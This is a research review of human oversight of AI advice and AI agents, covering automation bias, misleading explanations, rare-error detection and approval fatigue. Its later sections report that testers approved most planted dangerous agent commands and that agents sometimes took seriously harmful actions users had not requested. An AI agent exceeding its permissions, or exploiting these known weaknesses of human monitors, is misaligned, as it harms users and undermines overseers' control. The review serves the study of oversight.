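An earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), tested whether doctors respond to the stated source of advice or to its content. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine saw eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

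Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, a bias known as algorithm aversion, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Inaccurate advice made both groups of doctors less accurate, regardless of its label.

Reviewers can judge a grade differently depending on whether it is labelled as coming from a person or an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found this in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers were randomly told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, and then entered the grade they thought the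 work deserved.

The outcome was the gap between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points in either version.

| Version | Gap when a colleague gave the 5 | Gap when an AI gave the 5 | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

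When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The grade was 3 points too low on a ten-point scale, and teachers in both groups made up roughly half of that. The paper reports that the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the average gap of about 1.39 points under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject and county. Without it, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% refers to the size of the gap, not to how many more errors teachers missed or how many more students would receive an unfair grade.

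The label made no significant difference in the lenient version. The interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, but in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign that an AI is competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers were asked about the grader's ability only after they had entered their own grade, and they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. On average, the teachers were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. As with the radiologists, their stated opinion of AI poorly predicted how they treated its advice.

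The checklist made the fair grade easy to work out, so the experiment separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of finding a mistake. Real grading is more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

### Differences between reviewers

Averages can hide the fact that some reviewers catch almost every error and others almost none. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice, while 28% were wrong in both. Among the other doctors, 17% were right in both cases and 42% were wrong in both. Gaube and colleagues saw these results as a sign that some doctors are much more susceptible to wrong advice than others.

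Two cases per doctor are too few to show that some doctors are worse than others at overcoming inaccurate advice. Radiologists overcame it about half of the time. If they had all been equally good at this, about a quarter would still have been right twice and a quarter wrong twice by chance. The other doctors overcame it about 38% of the time, so 14% would be expected to be right twice and 39% wrong twice. The observed figures are only slightly more extreme. An organisation that wants to identify its weak reviewers needs to test each one on many more errors.

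There is better evidence that people differ in the underlying skill. David Dobolyi, Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six facial-recognition systems. Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that people who were naturally better at recognising faces matched the AI's judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the system. Dobolyi argues in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) that reviewers need testing just as AI models do, because the average person may be worse at the task than a given model.

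That seems right, but nobody in this study reviewed an AI's match, so the study can't show who would catch the AI's mistakes. Strong recognisers may agree with the software because both are usually right. They may also make some of the same errors, which would make their agreement a less useful check. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the software tends to make errors on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

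Confidence with technology may not make someone a better reviewer. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or rated their technological skills highly. It had no significant effect on teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or were less confident with technology. Some of these subgroup estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

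### Explanations as a remedy

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see how the AI reached it, an explanation should help. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written explanation from a language model, or nothing more. The AI raised their overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because they recognised more of the harmless moles. The table gives the change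 in accuracy in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Their overall gain was the largest only because the AI was usually right: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The differences in overall gain could be due to chance, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the bare prediction,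 and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

A persuasive explanation can increase errors because a language model can write one for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one. In this study, the language model explained each prediction after it had been made. In one case, the AI misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a warning sign of melanoma but can also occur in harmless moles. The language model rarely invented features, but it more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly visible, and a layperson can't easily judge how much they matter.

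Suppose an explanation sounds convincing in 90% of cases when the AI is right and 80% when the AI is wrong. A convincing explanation should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. A reviewer who treats it as strong evidence will accept too many wrong answers. Heat maps and similar images were less persuasive, perhaps because they require more interpretation.

The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from a wide range of skin conditions. AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls this "expertise as a firewall".

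The evidence for a firewall is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy by much. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. But someone who can't diagnose the remaining cases also meets that definition, so the measure partly reflects knowledge. Deference was also more common among physicians who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation before giving their own, which is one argument for having reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer.

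Written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). But physicians' accuracy improved least with these explanations, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the AI's prediction alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

Other research on skin cancer is more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Greater confidence and trust alone would be a doubtful benefit, since the laypeople also trusted the explanations that misled them. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, also reports an improvement in accuracy. Explanations may work better for specialists, who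 can check the features an AI mentions against what they see.

### When people rely on AI too much or too little

People may adjust too little for the quality of the advice, which would explain much of the conflicting evidence. In the pathology experiment, participants moved their estimates towards the AI's even when the AI's estimate was worse than their own, though less than when it was better.

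People are likely to rely too much on a poor AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and decided who was lying. When they used a low-quality AI without knowing its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers disclosed how accurate the AI was.

Underreliance is more likely when the AI is good and its users are experts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, which is the same double-counting that Kong and colleagues describe.

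Doctors' own accounts suggest that they may overrule an accurate AI too readily. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues asked 61 British heart specialists how confident they would need to be in a diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The average answers were between 65% and 69%. If two diagnoses are equally likely beforehand and the doctor's evidence is independent of the AI's, the doctor should overrule the AI only when their confidence is higher than the AI's chance of being right. A threshold of 65–69% therefore suits an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time, but is too low for a more accurate one. The specialists were reporting what they expected to do, and many said they would order more tests or seek a second opinion rather than choose immediately.

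The effect of expertise is less certain. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the medical students seemed to defer to it more than the physicians did. But DHInsights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors were no better than laypeople at noticing an AI's classification errors. In one, the doctors failed to notice that a treatment had no effect, even though they saw patients recover equally often without it. Expertise may help only with errors that the expert's knowledge can reveal. Spotting a useless treatment requires comparing recovery rates, which is a different skill from reading an X-ray.

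Findings on time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance. Their own study used a countdown, but time pressure in a pathology laboratory usually comes from the large number of samples rather than a time limit on each one.

A general warning may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who received a warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who received no warning. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly (24% and 21%). To know how much weight to give the advice, people also need to know how accurate the AI is on the kind of case in front of them.

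## Whether overseers can catch the errors

A reviewer who knows how often an AI is wrong still has to work out which outputs are wrong. This is a detection task, like looking for weapons in luggage X-rays, and people do it well only under certain conditions.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, organise these conditions into a framework. It grew out of a 2025 seminar and partly responds to the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring has three preconditions:

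- The overseer has access to evidence of the error in time to act on it. Someone checking an AI's report on a brain scan needs the scan as well as the report.
- The overseer notices the evidence, which takes attention, enough time and an interface that doesn't bury it.
- The overseer interprets the evidence correctly, which takes skill and a clear idea of what counts as a fault.

Intervention has two more:

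- The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to correct or stop the system.
- An effective intervention exists, and it doesn't cost too much time, effort or money.

An error gets through if there is no evidence of it, or if the overseer fails to notice the evidence, misinterprets it or cannot act on it. Suppose evidence is available for 90% of errors, and the overseer notices it 80% of the time, interprets it correctly 80% of the time and can act 90% of the time. Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the overseer stops about 52% of errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9).

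An organisation can check some of these conditions before it starts. Reading 10,000 outputs at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. If a manager allows two days for the job, the reviewer has about six seconds to read and judge each output.

Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the job of overseer, so each might leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but they do not show that organisations using it catch more errors.

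### Signal detection theory

A reviewer may miss errors because they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It uses the hit rate H, which here is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

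The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05. Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. These amounts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong outputs. The distance between their peaks is d′, so a reviewer with d′ = 0 is guessing. The reviewer rejects any output whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, whose position is c. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval.

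Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 60% of the wrong ones (H = 0.60) and 2% of the correct ones (F = 0.02). Then d′ is about 2.3 and c is 0.90. If the reviewer becomes more willing to approve outputs but can tell right from wrong just as well, d′ stays the same. H might fall to 0.30, in which case F falls to 0.0023 and c rises to 1.68.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors passed | Correct outputs rejected | Decisions that are right |
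|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 198 | 97.6% |
| H = 0.30 | 30 | 70 | 23 | 99.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

The reviewer who catches half as many errors makes more right decisions overall, because they reject far fewer correct outputs. An organisation that judges reviewers by their share of right decisions would therefore reward the one who lets more errors through.

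How willing a reviewer should be to object depends on the base rate of errors, p, and on how many times worse a missed error is than a needless rejection, k. The best cut-off is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′.

If missing an error and rejecting a correct output are equally bad (k = 1), the reviewer in the example should set c at about 2 and would then catch only 20 of the 100 errors. If a miss is 19 times as bad, c should be about 0.7. The reviewer would then catch 67 errors and reject about 300 correct outputs.

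However, a stricter reviewer with the same d′ would have to reject about 1,500 correct outputs to catch 90 of the 100 errors. Catching 90 while still rejecting only 2% of correct outputs requires a d′ of 3.3, which means giving the reviewer better evidence, more time or more training.

### Why people miss rare errors

People seem to become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, even if nobody asks them to be. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this low-prevalence effect in working radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 breast specialists at a large hospital. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the specialists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the specialists read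 the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the signs of cancer were visible.

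The values of d′ and c follow from the error rates. The radiologists leaned more towards "normal" in the clinic, as expected, but this explains only part of the difference. If d′ had stayed at 1.79, they would have missed about 17% of cancers at the clinic's false-alarm rate, not 30%, so they also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

This breakdown is rough because the study used only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Pooling 14 radiologists who have different cut-offs also lowers the calculated d′. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, although Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

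Other research suggests why d′ might fall. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

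The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so its reviewers face this problem more. This may be one reason why staff who correct 60% of an AI's mistakes would correct a much smaller share after a switch to a better model. However, the evidence comes from people searching images for known kinds of target, and errors in a legal summary or a computer program have no standard appearance. Such errors may be even harder to spot, or a glaring one may stand out more.

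The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right increased the detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

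*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success with scattering known targets through the task and giving feedback on each one. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in these extra trials. Planting fabricated citations in an AI's reports might therefore help reviewers spot other fabricated citations but not wrong dosages.

### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

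*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes visual search tasks from vigilance tasks. In a search task, such as reviewing a stack of reports, a person can look at each item for as long as necessary. In a vigilance task, such as monitoring a self-driving car or a chemical plant, the person has to notice a signal that may soon disappear. In the best-known vigilance experiments, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as time went on.

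*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on Mackworth's work to argue that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers automated what they could because they considered human operators unreliable, and then left those operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurred.

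Bainbridge saw several problems with this arrangement:

- A computer can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, human judgement is a poor standard for checking it.
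- Operators who control a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing, and may arrive up to half an hour before their shift to do so. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer lacks that picture and must act on very little information.
- Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.
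- Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An alarm can monitor for rare faults without fatigue, but someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge also recommended practice on simulators, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training because their operators so rarely intervene.

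The argument that the monitor has an "impossible task" is strongest when checking an answer means working it out again. Checking can be much easier. A programmer can run a test on code that would have taken days to write, and a doctor may know something about a patient that the AI was never given. In such cases, an overseer can help catch errors even if the AI is better at the task overall.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, objects that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a problem to remove or control. It argues that this variation is also an asset, since few of the field's usual solutions would work if people couldn't adapt. This is a good reason not to judge people only by the share of errors they catch. An operator who improvises during an unforeseen failure may prevent a disaster, and a test that uses known errors can't measure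 that ability.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

The experiments on rare targets did not involve AI, and Bainbridge's operators monitored much simpler machines. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI had started to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

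Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they see the advice.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants accepted 42% of the wrong advice there. The group that answered first did not get significantly worse at classifying the sounds unaided, so the recordings had probably not become harder.

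Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Participants had evidence that the AI had become less accurate, at least by the end. Someone who is right 80% of the time unaided would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. But nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had to decide whether the AI was getting worse or they were. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

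Forming a view first made no significant difference overall, and in the last block the group that answered first scored lower (52% against 65%). Individual scores varied so widely that this gap could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that an independent answer protects people from bad advice. The trial of doctors using GPT-4 also found no clear advantage in answering first. Recording an initial answer is still useful because it shows when the AI changed someone's mind.

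The researchers propose two standards for successful oversight: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. When the AI was working well, the participants failed the first standard, scoring 81% with a system that was 90% accurate. They met it in the later blocks, but by then they failed the second standard because they were doing worse than people without AI.

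The experiment has important limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand to produce the errors they wanted, and reliability always fell in the same order. Because the sound and picture stopped matching at the same time as the AI's accuracy fell to zero, the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also had no patients to examine. The AI's errors were common, so the results don't show how well doctors catch rare ones, though the low-prevalence research suggests they would do worse.

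One doctor is also badly placed to spot a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy. Suppose the error rate rises from 4% to 10%. A doctor who sees ten cases would expect 0.4 errors before the change and one after it, a difference indistinguishable from chance. A hospital that audits 500 cases would expect 20 errors before and 50 after, far outside normal variation. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the job of detecting malfunctions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to correcting single outputs in real time. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) likewise treats clinicians' vigilance as an unreliable safeguard.

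### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and changing code. A user who must approve some of these steps has to both get their own work done and check that the agent does nothing harmful.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents are almost impossible to check well. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can read them. Each request for approval requires the user to remember what the agent has done and work out what might happen next. After many requests, people develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Relying on the agent may also weaken the skills people need to judge its work.

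The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users who approve whatever sounds confident will teach agents to sound confident, which makes careful checking even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies:

- Have users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
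- Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all of its changes together.
- Use automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.
- Plant known errors in the agent's output, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.
- Schedule breaks and rotate reviewers between tasks.
- Don't let people review output if they benefit from its approval, and don't reward them for speed.

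This position paper doesn't test whether these remedies work for agents. The heart-sound experiment is a reason to doubt the first. Bainbridge warned against a version of the fourth, arguing that if designers artificially make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting it. Planting a few errors and revealing them afterwards may avoid this. None of the radiologists in the mammogram study reported recognising a planted case, and Evans and colleagues suggested using the method for routine quality checks. Tracking how often people miss planted errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

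One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user must follow a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgment. A better interface also cannot fix a workload that leaves people too tired to read it.

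### What the approval data show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

To measure how well people detect errors, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. The reviewer in the invented case approves 97% of outputs and still catches 60 of 100 errors. A 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in them, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way.

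Anthropic ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the testers rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject requests (3%), their d′ was only about 0.8, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, not just too willing to approve. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different groups.

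Anthropic also tested an automatic check on the same dangerous commands. The check is a separate AI classifier that evaluates each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, about 5% of the 116 that the check missed.

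In August 2026, Anthropic made this automatic check the default for most individual and team users, replacing requests for approval before each action. Anthropic reasons that people asked to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day start approving actions without reviewing them carefully, so a check aimed at dangerous actions protects them better than more requests would. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

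The company was testing its own product, and the comparison probably favors the automatic check somewhat. The testers had no stake in the code and may have assumed, correctly, that they could not cause real damage. A programmer protecting their own files might look more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The clearly dangerous commands may also have been easier for the check to catch than real ones. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

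Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

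Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. The difference supports Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue, and their advice to automate some checks and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. It doesn't show that people have no useful role, because examining one important change is a very different task from answering the sixtieth request of the day. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says the check doesn't replace careful human review there.

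The automatic check also makes the remaining human task harder in one respect, because it makes dangerous actions rarer. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous and the check blocks 89 of them, 11 remain, or about one in 900. At that rate, a person reviewing the rest would probably miss most of them. They would also see too few failures to notice if the check stopped working, a problem Bainbridge raised in asking who monitors the alarm. Developers can address this by regularly testing the check on known dangerous commands in a safe environment and telling users when its catch rate falls.

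## Whether the tool fits the work and gets used

An automatic check can identify a dangerous error and still make no difference if its warning comes too late or goes unread. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is an unusually well-studied example. Researchers have measured how good its AI tool's advice is, how often clinicians follow it, whether they make fewer errors and whether their patients get better.

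Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and often no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the officers' notes and decisions for mistakes.

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, launched in February 2024, officers clicked a button in the patient's record to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, gave the advice one of the top two ratings in 85 of them, and found none of it harmful. But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited use to officers having to interrupt the consultation to ask for help. Officers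 who are confident in a wrong diagnosis also have no reason to click the button.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model responds with one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
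- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible safety problem and appears as a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. If the check ran too early, the notes would be only half-written. As a compromise, Penda ran it when the officer moved between fields. This still failed when officers wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so Penda had to coach those officers to write during the consultation.

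Speed also affected the choice of model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do better on hard medical questions, but they are slower. Penda chose GPT-4o because officers could act on its advice only if it arrived in time. Even GPT-4o became too slow when many officers used it at once, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers then reworked the software to respond in under three seconds on average.

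### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings when there are many of them or many are unhelpful. Because of it, a more sensitive tool can prevent fewer errors. Suppose a tool gives an officer 10 warnings a day, 6 of them useful, and the officer acts on 80% of the useful ones, fixing 4.8 problems a day. A more sensitive version gives 30 warnings a day, 9 of them useful, but the officer, now less attentive, acts on only half of the useful ones and fixes 4.5 problems a day.

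Penda found several causes of alert fatigue during testing. Closing a red pop-up counted as leaving a field, so it triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another pop-up. The tool also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but officers would have had to write much more detailed notes than usual to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, since a diagnosis depends on them, but had to stop the tool from prompting for children's blood pressure, which its clinics don't routinely measure.

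AI Consult has no numerical threshold to adjust. Penda changed what counted as red by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples.

Officers still received a lot of feedback. During the rollout in early 2025, the tool produced 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or seven to eight per visit. At the start, about 45% of visits triggered a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the notes. Some officers complained of alert fatigue and of red alerts they thought were wrong. One said the tool treated a single immediate dose of a medicine as an incomplete treatment plan.

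### The 2025 quality study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits in the AI group, while the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

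Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check of some part of the notes still gave a red alert. In the first month, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had barely changed what they did. Some alerts didn't appear reliably, and some officers didn't know that red alerts were important.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in that first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen them.

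From March, Penda coached officers individually, chose colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed officers how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The officers who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end, possibly because they had lost interest.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each visit came from. Errors were less common in the AI group, by the amounts shown in the table.

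| Type of error | First month | From March (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the later improvement. The coaching may well have helped, but the software also became faster and more reliable, and the study can't separate the two effects.

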